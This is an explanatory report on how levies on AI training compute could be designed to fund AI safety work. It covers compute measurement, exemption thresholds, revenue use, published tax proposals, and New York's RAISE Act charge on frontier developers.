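# Exemption thresholds and revenue splits in levies on AI training compute that fund AI safety

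## What a levy on training compute is and what its designers must decide

A levy on training compute is a compulsory charge on AI developers based on how much computation they use to train their models. The revenue would fund AI safety, meaning research into how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the testing of new models, and the public bodies that oversee them. No country appeared to have such a levy as of July 2026. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of taxes that politicians, firms and scholars have suggested for the industry, mentions a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, but no levy on training compute in force. Designers can draw on similar charges that already exist in banking, oil transport and the supervision of online platforms.

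### Counting training compute

A developer trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through it while a computer adjusts its parameters, the numerical values inside it. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Nvidia's A100 AI chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, so one A100 running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

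Nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the top speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually reach. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on the H100, a later Nvidia chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, the training run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 56 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips for a little over three weeks.

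Utilisation is the least certain term in this formula. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. An authority that knew only the chip-hours could therefore be out by a factor of three. It can check its result against a second estimate, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the model trains). The six comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Even where analysts have to guess some of the inputs, the chip-based and parameter-based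 estimates typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. The study mostly recommends the chip-based estimate to regulators, because it is simpler and reveals less about a model's design.

The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That tolerance suits deciding whether a model is large enough to fall under a rule. In a levy, a 30% error in the FLOP count would make the bill wrong by the same percentage, so a levy would probably need stricter records and an audit.

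The definition of training compute matters as much as the arithmetic. The Commission includes the compute a developer spends on generating private synthetic data, even data it later discards. It excludes model evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model used to teach a smaller one. These exclusions are reasonable for classifying a model, but each would leave some compute outside a levy. A developer could train a very large parent, never release it, and sell only the smaller model. The levy would have to cover unreleased models to close that gap. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training that makes models safer in any definition of training compute, because the same techniques often make models more capable.

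### Levy, tax and fee

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines taxes as compulsory, unrequited payments to a government or a supranational authority, where "unrequited" means that what taxpayers get back is not normally in proportion to what they pay. With a regulatory fee, by contrast, a firm pays for a specific piece of regulatory work that it causes. The Australian Department of Finance's *What is the Australian Government Charging Policy?* caps such a fee at the efficient cost of the work.

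A levy lies between the two. The Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Government Cost Recovery Policy* describes it as a charge for something government provides to a group, such as an industry, rather than to any one firm. It is legally a tax and needs its own taxation Act, but the money goes to activities for the group that pays. Nobody can trace the cost of those activities to single firms, so the authority uses proxies to divide it among them, as the department's *Regulatory Activities* explains.

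A public institute that tests a developer's model before release can charge that developer a fee. Research into how to detect deception in AI models generally has no single customer to charge, but a levy can fund it, using training compute as a proxy for each developer's share. Such a levy fits the Australian definition only loosely, because safety research would also benefit people who never train a model. The more widely the money is spent, the more the levy looks like an ordinary tax with an earmark. In the United States, the label can also affect how many votes a bill needs. Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority, as Faivre and Cen note, while other bills often need a supermajority to get past a filibuster.

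### Why safety work attracts too little money

A developer that pays for a better test of dangerous capabilities bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use the test once it is published, and the public gains from fewer accidents. Suppose the test costs $10 million to develop and would save each of six developers $4 million. Any one developer would lose $6 million by paying alone, although the six together would gain $14 million, before counting any benefit to the public. Each also has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call this kind of product a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude those who don't pay.

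Faivre and Cen apply this reasoning to standards, incident reporting, evaluation tools and auditing, which in their view no single company will fully fund. They add that developers collect the profits of frontier work while society and later generations bear the risk of catastrophe. Public budgets have provided little of the missing money. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, the US standards agency, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

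The argument covers only some safety work. It is much stronger for published research and for tests that every developer can use than for training that makes a product reliable or helps the company avoid lawsuits. A developer has its own reasons to pay for that training and can keep the results to itself, so levy money spent there would partly replace money it would have spent anyway.

### The decisions, in order

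Designers of a levy on training compute must decide its base, payer, rate, exemption threshold, use of revenue and national share. The order matters because each choice limits the ones after it.

The **levy base** is the quantity used to calculate the bill. Compute has practical advantages as a base. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as detectable and measurable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. Compute also rises with a developer's spending, which keeps the burden on small developers light. But it is only a rough measure of danger. The paper warns that some narrow models need little compute and could still do serious harm. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

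Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue instead for a surcharge on the tokens that models process for paying users, because it captures value where people use AI rather than where companies host it. That surcharge would not apply to training. For a levy on training compute, the choice between FLOP and chip-hours affects how much a developer owes. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and chips perform about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in the common 16-bit one. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit would therefore pay up to twice as much under a FLOP levy for the same hours on the same chips.

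**Payer.** The law can charge the developer, the owner of the data centre, or a cloud company that collects the money from its customers as a shop collects sales tax. Cloud companies cannot do this for developers that own their chips, so those developers would have to file for themselves. Many smaller firms take an existing model and train it a little further for their own purposes. One reason to have a threshold is that a levy on all training could discourage this useful work, as Faivre and Cen point out.

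Leakage occurs when a charged activity moves to a place, or changes to a form, where no charge applies. A developer might move a training run to a data centre abroad, or train a model less and run it for longer each time it answers.

The incidence of a levy is who bears its cost after prices adjust, regardless of who is legally required to pay it. A developer with few rivals may pass the levy on to its customers, while one that cannot raise its prices has to accept lower profits or smaller training runs.

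**Rate.** A tax meant to discourage a harm should equal the damage done by each extra unit of the taxed activity, and for catastrophic risk nobody can estimate that damage with any confidence. A levy that only has to raise money doesn't need the estimate. Its designers can write a fixed rate in dollars per FLOP into law and let the revenue vary with the amount of training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If the developers who pay increased their training compute at that pace, the same rate would raise more than four times as much each year as the year before.

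Under a cost-recovery levy, the authority instead fixes a budget and divides it by the total training compute of all payers to get the rate. This secures its income, but a developer cannot know its own bill until it knows how much compute the other payers have used. Because the budget is fixed, each exemption raises the bills of the remaining payers, whereas under a fixed rate it only reduces the fund's income.

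**Threshold.** Let x be a developer's training compute, T the exemption threshold and t the rate per FLOP. A developer at or below T owes nothing. Above it, the bill can take three forms:

- Cliff threshold: t·x
- Allowance: t·(x − T)
- Banded rate: t₁·x₁ + t₂·x₂ + … + tₙ·xₙ, where xₖ is the part of x that falls within band k and tₖ is the rate for that band

Suppose the threshold T is 10^26 FLOP and the rate t is $1 million per 10^25 FLOP. A firm that trains with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP owes nothing under either an allowance or a cliff. A firm that trains with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP owes $100,000 under an allowance, which applies the rate only to compute above the threshold. Under a cliff it owes $10.1 million, because the rate applies to all its compute. The charge under a cliff therefore jumps by t·T, or $10 million, at the threshold. The two firms' compute differs by only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which comes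 to $200,000 at the stated rate.

A developer that expects to land slightly above a cliff has reason to stay below it, or to restructure its business so that it appears to. Faivre and Cen expect such restructuring around any cutoff based on training compute. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because under the Commission's 30% tolerance a developer whose true figure is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^25. That estimate would save it $12 million under the cliff and $2 million under the allowance.

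Cliffs remain in use because they are easy to explain and raise more money than an allowance at the same rate. An allowance gives up the rate times the threshold (t·T) for every developer above the line. The size tests in AI statutes are also cliffs, though crossing them usually triggers a legal obligation rather than a payment. A banded rate can combine a free first band with higher rates for the largest developers. An allowance is the simplest case, with a free band and a single rate above it. If the first 10^26 FLOP are free, compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is charged at $0.5 million per 10^25 FLOP, and everything above that is charged at $1 million per 10^25 FLOP, a developer that uses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP owes $45 million plus $50 million, or $95 million.

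Under cost recovery, the fund's income is the same whatever the exemption threshold, so the comparison changes. The table divides a $100 million budget among three hypothetical developers.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No exemption | Cliff at 10^26 | Allowance of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^26 | $60.0m | $66.7m | $71.4m |
| 3 × 10^26 | $30.0m | $33.3m | $28.6m |
| 1 × 10^26 | $10.0m | $0 | $0 |

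Under the cliff, both remaining payers make up what the smallest developer would have paid. Under the allowance, the largest developer makes up all of that amount and a little more, because the middle developer pays less than it would with no exemption.

**Use of revenue.** Unless the statute earmarks the money, a finance ministry can spend it on anything. Even with an earmark, designers must decide whether the fund should pay for researchers' time, testing or computing capacity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and asks whether extra compute for safety should come from capability research or from customers. When much safety progress happens without dedicated compute, slowing capability research is the better option in the model because it gives that progress more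 time, and extra safety compute adds relatively little. In that situation, a levy fund would do better to spend its money on researchers than on computing capacity.

**National share.** The national share is the part of the revenue that the collecting country keeps. The rest can go to a pooled fund, which spends money from several countries or their firms under joint rules. Governments, like developers, are tempted to let others pay for research, since research that one country funds also protects the others. A country with large developers can collect the levy and must pay for its own oversight, while countries without them share the risk but collect no revenue. Developers could also pay an international body directly, and under the OECD's definition a compulsory payment to a supranational authority can still be a tax.

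## Proposals to tax AI compute and spend the money on safety

Published proposals leave most of these design decisions open. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, links AI hardware to safety spending most directly. In one sentence at the end of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He suggests no rate, exemption or way of sharing the money between countries. The rest of his paper concerns the size of the budget, which matters to a levy because a tax base that can easily raise $100 million may be unable to raise $100 billion.

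### How large a safety budget

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, mostly by limiting their economic activity, to deal with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%.

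What people would pay to escape a risk is not yet a budget, since the money might achieve little. In Jones's model, one representative person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of several years, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. At the best choice, one more dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

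s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where η is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of future life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and the person should spend slightly less than 1.8% of income on safety.

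The full model allows for diminishing returns and for some risk that no amount of money can remove. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This figure falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

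Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the share of risk that spending could remove from 0% to 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. When Jones raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 12.8%.

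The baseline figure looks too high given Jones's own value of life, $10 million. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person almost 1.6 years' income, or about $134,000, and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model counts spending over a ten-year period but values later life as a multiple of one year's consumption. With consistent units, the baseline would probably justify no spending, because a whole year's output would lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, worth $25,000 per person. Larger risks could still justify a great deal of spending. If the initial risk were 10%, spending a year's output would be worth $250,000 per person.

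The case for a modest levy doesn't depend on these large figures. A budget of $1 billion a year costs about $3 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit covers the cost when the spending lowers the chance of everyone in the country dying by about one in three million. It is an empirical question whether safety research achieves even that. In slides for a July 2025 meeting, Jones listed the evidence on effectiveness among the matters still to settle.

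The size of the budget also limits the choice of tax. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP, the level Jones treats as a minimum, at more than $310 billion a year. A levy that doubled the price of training would raise that much only if developers still spent the same amount on training, excluding the levy. A budget of this size would therefore need a much broader tax. Public bodies currently ask for far less. According to Faivre and Cen, NIST requested $73 million for its AI work in the 2027 fiscal year, which a levy on a few large developers could plausibly cover.

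### A levy to pay for oversight

Faivre and Cen see three purposes for an AI tax: discouraging harmful activity, moving money to the people who bear AI's costs, and funding public oversight. The choice of tax base depends on the purpose. A tax that discourages harm should apply as closely as possible to the harmful activity, whereas one that redistributes gains can apply to profits. For oversight, they suggest a base that reflects how much supervision a company's work requires, such as frontier training compute or high-risk deployments. Such a tax could work like a user fee or, in their phrase, a "safety levy".

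Faivre and Cen's precedent is the fees that tobacco companies pay to help fund the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that regulates their products. A similar charge on AI developers would give regulators a regular income that didn't depend on annual budget negotiations. Faivre and Cen don't design the levy in detail or take a position on which AI tax a government should prefer.

They consider compute cutoffs "brittle". For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxing profits above an ordinary level, which would reach the companies that gain most without anyone having to define a large model. But a developer that trains models with investors' money and has yet to make a profit could pay nothing for years, even if it was training some of the most capable models in the world.

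Another of their ideas is to classify companies by what they tell their customers. The government could tax all the data-centre activity of any company that advertises an AI product, without having to decide which computations count as AI. This would also discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI. The approach suits a tax on commercial activity better than a safety levy, because a laboratory could avoid the levy by training a model for internal use and advertising nothing.

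### Taxing chips, tokens or data

Much of the economic writing on AI taxes is motivated less by safety than by the worry that revenue from income and payroll taxes will fall if AI replaces workers. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue that governments will have to shift the main burden of taxation away from labour. They distinguish taxes on the AI services people consume from taxes on the capital that produces them. They think it may also become desirable, in the longer term, to tax the resources that artificial general intelligence (AGI) accumulates for itself.

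Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish between taxing a stock and taxing a flow, as the economist Brian Albrecht explains in his newsletter *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. A stock tax is a tax on owning a chip or data centre, even one that stands idle, while a flow tax is based on how much computation somebody uses.

Under a safety levy designed as a stock tax, inspectors can count chips without estimating how much each was used. But the tax is the same for a chip that spends the year training a frontier model as for one that forecasts the weather. A levy on training FLOP avoids this because it taxes a flow. It still applies to production, since training is an investment that the developer pays for once before selling access to the model for months or years. In Korinek and Lockwood's terms, such a levy is therefore more like a tax on machinery than a sales tax on chatbots.

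Irwin and colleagues propose taxing consumption through a token tax, charged as a percentage of what a provider bills for tokens. The tax covers only final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below a set threshold would also pay nothing, which should protect smaller domestic firms, but the paper gives no figure for the threshold. Each country would collect the tax on tokens used within its borders, so even a country with no AI developers would receive revenue.

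The tax would be hard to audit. Cloud companies would first compare a provider's reported tokens with their own records. If that failed, they would apply a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have yet to develop reliable methods for the first two stages, so for now auditors would need inside access. The token count for the same sentence also varies with the language and with how a model splits up text. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no outside cloud provider to report its use.

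Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, but they think FLOP are a poor measure of economic value. If a provider found a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, its FLOP tax would halve, although the output would be just as useful to the customer. This objection is weaker against a safety levy, which doesn't need to track what customers gain. A token tax would collect nothing from a model that a developer kept for its own use, however dangerous the model was. Part of the objection still applies to training, because as algorithms improve, the levy on a given level of capability falls unless legislators raise the rate. Irwin and colleagues also leave room for combining the two taxes.

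Governments could also tax training data. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) discusses a version inspired by a "data dividend" for California, whose designers suggested spending the revenue on education or on savings bonds for babies. A data tax could return money to the shared pool of online material that developers use to train their models. Governments would also find it easier to deal with companies than to ask every individual for permission. The paper leaves open whether to tax the company that trains a model or the one that builds a product on it, whether only high-revenue companies should pay, and how to count the unique data points in a training set.

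Training compute is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as does one with 200 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. A compute levy would charge both developers the same, while a tax per token of data would charge the second developer half as much as the first. If the data tax counted only unique data, a developer could also train on the same text several times without paying more, whereas a compute levy would charge for every pass. Compute is the better base for a safety levy. The stronger reason to tax data is to compensate the people who produced it.

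### Bills in the United States

Politicians have also proposed AI taxes for purposes other than safety. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies and use the proceeds to start a public investment fund. The threshold for the tax is $200 million in gross receipts. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology companies pay into an AI Horizon Fund to support workers, infrastructure and measures against environmental damage. Representative Greg Casar's bill would place an excise tax on tokens.

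Gross receipts are easier to verify than training compute because companies already record their sales. But thresholds based on the two measures can exempt different companies. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion to train its first model may have almost no sales, while a software company with $300 million in sales may have trained only a small model for sorting customers' emails. A receipts test would exempt the laboratory but not the software company. That makes sense for a tax meant to share the profits of AI, but receipts are a poor guide to which companies create the need for safety work.

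A one-time tax also fits a wealth fund better than an annual research budget, although a government could spend the fund's investment returns on research. At a 3% return, for example, a $10 billion fund could pay out $300 million a year without spending its capital. Faivre and Cen mention no spending on safety research in their descriptions of the Sanders and Kelly funds.

### Requiring safety work instead of money

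A government could skip the tax and require developers to devote a share of their compute to safety. If the share were 5%, a developer that used 10^27 FLOP a year would have to set aside 5 × 10^25, or about 28 million hours on H100 chips at 50% utilisation, worth $56 million at a price of $2 per chip-hour. No agency would have to collect or distribute any money, and the safety work would take place where researchers have access to the newest models.

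The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, since a developer could relabel some of its ordinary product work. A developer that already devoted 5% of its compute to safety would not have to change anything. Even a company that complied in good faith could keep its results private, and public testing bodies would receive no income. The duty would also restrict the contribution to chip time, whereas a fund could hire people if safety research needed them more than chips.

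A levy with a credit would avoid some of these problems. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems score well on public safety benchmarks, but warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. The credit could instead reward developers for giving chip time to outside researchers. A developer that owed $50 million might pay $30 million in cash and provide $20 million of chip time to universities or a public institute. The recipients could confirm they received it, so the contribution would be easier to check than work inside the company. The government would still need to set a fair price for the chip time, since developers would have reason to overvalue it.

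### The objection to taxing an input

Albrecht advises anyone who wants to increase output to avoid compute taxes, which he compares to tariffs. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* distinguishes taxing the final users of AI from taxing computing resources, and calls the second a major departure for the US tax system. The foundation expects governments to measure computing resources in tokens, the unit Irwin and colleagues use for their tax on final consumption. A tax measured in tokens is therefore open to this objection only if businesses pay it on what they use in production.

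Economic theory partly supports the objection. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people consume, not the inputs to production. Suppose a company can complete a task with $100 of compute or $105 of engineers' time, so it chooses compute. A 10% tax raises the price of compute to $110, and the company switches to engineers. The task now uses $5 more in resources than necessary, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would not have changed the company's choice.

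The example assumes compute harms nobody else. If using it imposed an expected cost of $20 on other people, its full cost would be $120, and the switch to engineers would be an improvement. This is the usual case for taxing a harmful activity. Faivre and Cen add that where harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, the tax should apply close to the source rather than to the eventual customer. Dangerous models fit that description fairly well, because an unprotected model cannot be recalled once it is released. The argument is weaker in that the $20 is a guess and plenty of training creates little danger.

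A levy that only has to pay for oversight doesn't depend on that figure, and it can be small. By a standard approximation, the economic loss from a tax rises with the square of its rate:

Loss ≈ ½ × ε × r² × B

where ε is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%, r is the tax as a share of the price, and B is spending before the tax. Suppose developers spend $10 billion on training and ε is 1. A 1% levy would raise about $100 million and cause a loss of about $0.5 million. At 10%, the levy would raise about $900 million and the loss would be about $50 million. The loss per dollar raised would be roughly eleven times as high, though still less than six cents. These sums leave out any harm that the levy prevents and any training that moves abroad.

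Supporters cannot fully claim both that a levy does little damage to production and that it discourages dangerous training. A levy of 1% does little of either because developers hardly notice it. Setting a levy high enough to change their behaviour would require a much better estimate of the harm. Opponents of a small levy can still ask why the money shouldn't come from general taxation. One reason is fairness, because developers create the need for oversight, and another is that a levy gives the regulator a dependable income. Neither reason would justify relying on compute taxes for hundreds of billions of dollars of general revenue, and Albrecht and Reason's objection is strongest against that use.

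Only the token tax includes a rule for dividing revenue between countries. An empty cell in the table means that the proposal, or Faivre and Cen's description of it, does not specify that point.

| Proposal | Base | Exemption | Use of revenue | International share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU tax (Jones) | GPUs | | Safety research | |
| Safety levy (Faivre and Cen) | Activity that creates a need for oversight, such as frontier training compute | | Public oversight of AI | |
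| Tax on final AI services (Korinek and Lockwood) | Consumption of AI services | Productive investment | General revenue, as taxes on labour decline | |
| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | Amount billed for tokens in final use | Business use; companies below an unspecified revenue threshold | General revenue | Each country taxes the tokens used there |
| Data tax (*Generative AI and the Digital Commons*) | Training data, possibly by unique data points | Possibly all but high-revenue companies | Digital and other public goods | |
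| Sanders bill | Company stock, taxed once | Size test of $200 million in gross receipts | Public investment fund | |
| Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology companies | | Workers, infrastructure and environmental measures | |

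## New York's charge on frontier developers and the size tests in AI laws

New York has already enacted a charge on large AI developers, though it is much narrower than the proposals above. The charge is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Act requires companies with the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the charge funds the state office that administers these requirements. Training compute helps determine which developers pay, but they aren't charged per FLOP.

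Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it placed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amending bill replaced the main text and aligned it with SB 53, California's 2025 law on the same subject. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026.

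### Who pays in New York

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Without the word "integer", a developer that trained partly in whole-number formats could argue that those operations didn't count. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Only *large* frontier developers pay the charge, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

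A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory owned by a big technology group therefore counts the whole group's revenue, while one with many investors but no controlling owner counts only its own sales. The money investors put in is not revenue.

The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in New York. A developer that trains its model in Texas and offers it to New Yorkers is therefore covered. To avoid the charge, it would have to leave the New York market, since moving its headquarters or data centre would not be enough. The same rule would protect a compute levy against leakage, at least in a market that developers are unwilling to leave.

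Academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York is exempt, as is Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's research institutions. Universities elsewhere have no such exemption. Many have revenue above $500 million, although few could afford to train a model of this size.

### A share of an unknown total

Under the Act, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which mainly regulates banks and insurers, must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs such as overheads. The Act doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, or set a budget, minimum payment or cap. It leaves these matters to DFS, whose new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can write rules.

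The choice of formula could change a developer's bill many times over. In this example, DIGIT has to recover $10 million from three hypothetical developers:

| Developer | Group revenue | Training compute (FLOP) | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $360bn | 3 × 10^26 | $3.3m | $9.0m | $3.0m |
| B | $36bn | 5 × 10^26 | $3.3m | $0.9m | $5.0m |
| C | $4bn | 2 × 10^26 | $3.3m | $0.1m | $2.0m |

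Under a revenue formula, Company A would pay 90% of the cost of supervising AI, even if it earned most of its revenue from phones or advertising. If the cost were split by compute, B would pay half because it uses the most training compute. This split would also turn New York's charge into a small levy on training compute, which the wording of the Act seems to allow. Equal shares would be the easiest to calculate but would burden C the most.

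By late November 2026, DFS did not appear to have adopted a formula. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from that period, mentions assessment payments but gives no amount or method. DIGIT was still new. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The portal where developers must register opened on November 10.

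The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) has experience with charges of this kind. It regulates more than 3,000 financial institutions and meets all its costs through assessments on the firms it oversees. Its closest precedent for a small group of payers is the charge on cryptocurrency companies. Only 22 companies held the necessary licence when DFS proposed the charge in December 2022, CoinDesk (2022) reported. Licensed companies make quarterly payments based on estimated costs, followed by a final adjustment for the year, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

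The crypto rule took effect in April 2023, about a year after the legislature authorised the charge. At the same pace, DFS would have a rule for AI developers by about April 2027, several months after they must register. Quarterly estimates would make the bills only partly predictable, because each bill also depends on how many developers share the charge. When thousands of banks share a charge, one departure hardly changes the others' bills. But if the $10 million in the example were divided equally and developer C left New York, the other two would each owe $5 million instead of $3.3 million.

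### What the money can pay for

The New York charge is a cost-recovery levy, so DFS can collect no more than it spends on administering the Act. That work includes reviewing incident reports and publishing an annual summary of them. DFS cannot use the assessment to pay for open-ended research into making AI safer.

New York is paying for research and testing separately. Hochul opened the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University in November, with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety plans. If DIGIT paid the centre for those reviews, DIGIT could perhaps pass the cost on to developers, but the centre's wider research would need other funding.

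The charge makes large frontier developers cover the cost of supervising smaller ones. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue pay nothing, but they must also report serious incidents, and DIGIT must review their reports. The sums are probably small, and one reason to accept the arrangement is that a fee for each report would discourage small companies from reporting.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share. This ban is a stronger sanction than the fines. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. If a company pays late, DIGIT can demand an amount equal to the unpaid assessment, which would double the bill if it is added to the assessment itself.

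The revenue test is a cliff threshold. Suppose ten developers split a $10 million charge equally. A developer with revenue of $499 million would owe nothing, while one with $501 million would owe $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue. Few companies would hold back sales to avoid that. But if the rule had to raise $1 billion for safety research, the second developer would owe $100 million, or about 20% of its revenue. New York's threshold works well enough because the charge is small, so it offers little support for using the same cliff in a large research levy.

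### Compute and revenue tests compared

The EU's AI Act draws its main line for large models at a tenth of New York's level. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the line if it has comparable capabilities. Developers above the line have to assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not charge them for supervision. (The EU does charge very large online platforms, under a different law.)

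California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, uses the same test as New York for a frontier developer, 10^26 operations, and, as Davis Polk (2026) notes, the same test for a large one, $500 million in annual revenue. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. Unlike New York, it does not bill developers for the cost of administering its law.

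At 50% utilisation and $2 per hour for an H100 chip, reaching the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million in chip time, and reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Switching to a faster 8-bit format might halve the chip cost, but a developer would still need tens of millions of dollars to cross the American threshold.

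This weakens one argument for the revenue test, which is that it serves the reasonable aim of protecting small companies from rules written for large ones. A company that has paid for a training run of 10^26 FLOP is not small in any ordinary sense, even if it has never sold anything. It can pay with money from investors instead of customers. As an exemption from a $1 million charge, the revenue test therefore mostly separates companies by where their money comes from.

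A better argument for it is that a laboratory may have little time or staff to spare for heavy compliance duties before it releases its first product. That argument applies more to audits and quarterly reports than to charges. A government could charge a new laboratory for oversight from the start but give it longer to meet the audit and reporting requirements.

All three laws apply their compute test to a single model. A developer that trained ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would use nine times the American limit in total without becoming a frontier developer. A per-model test may be sensible when the concern is one very capable model. A levy based on a developer's total training compute would have to add the runs together, so it could not use the same test unchanged.

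### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most detailed federal bill on the subject, divides developers into three tiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

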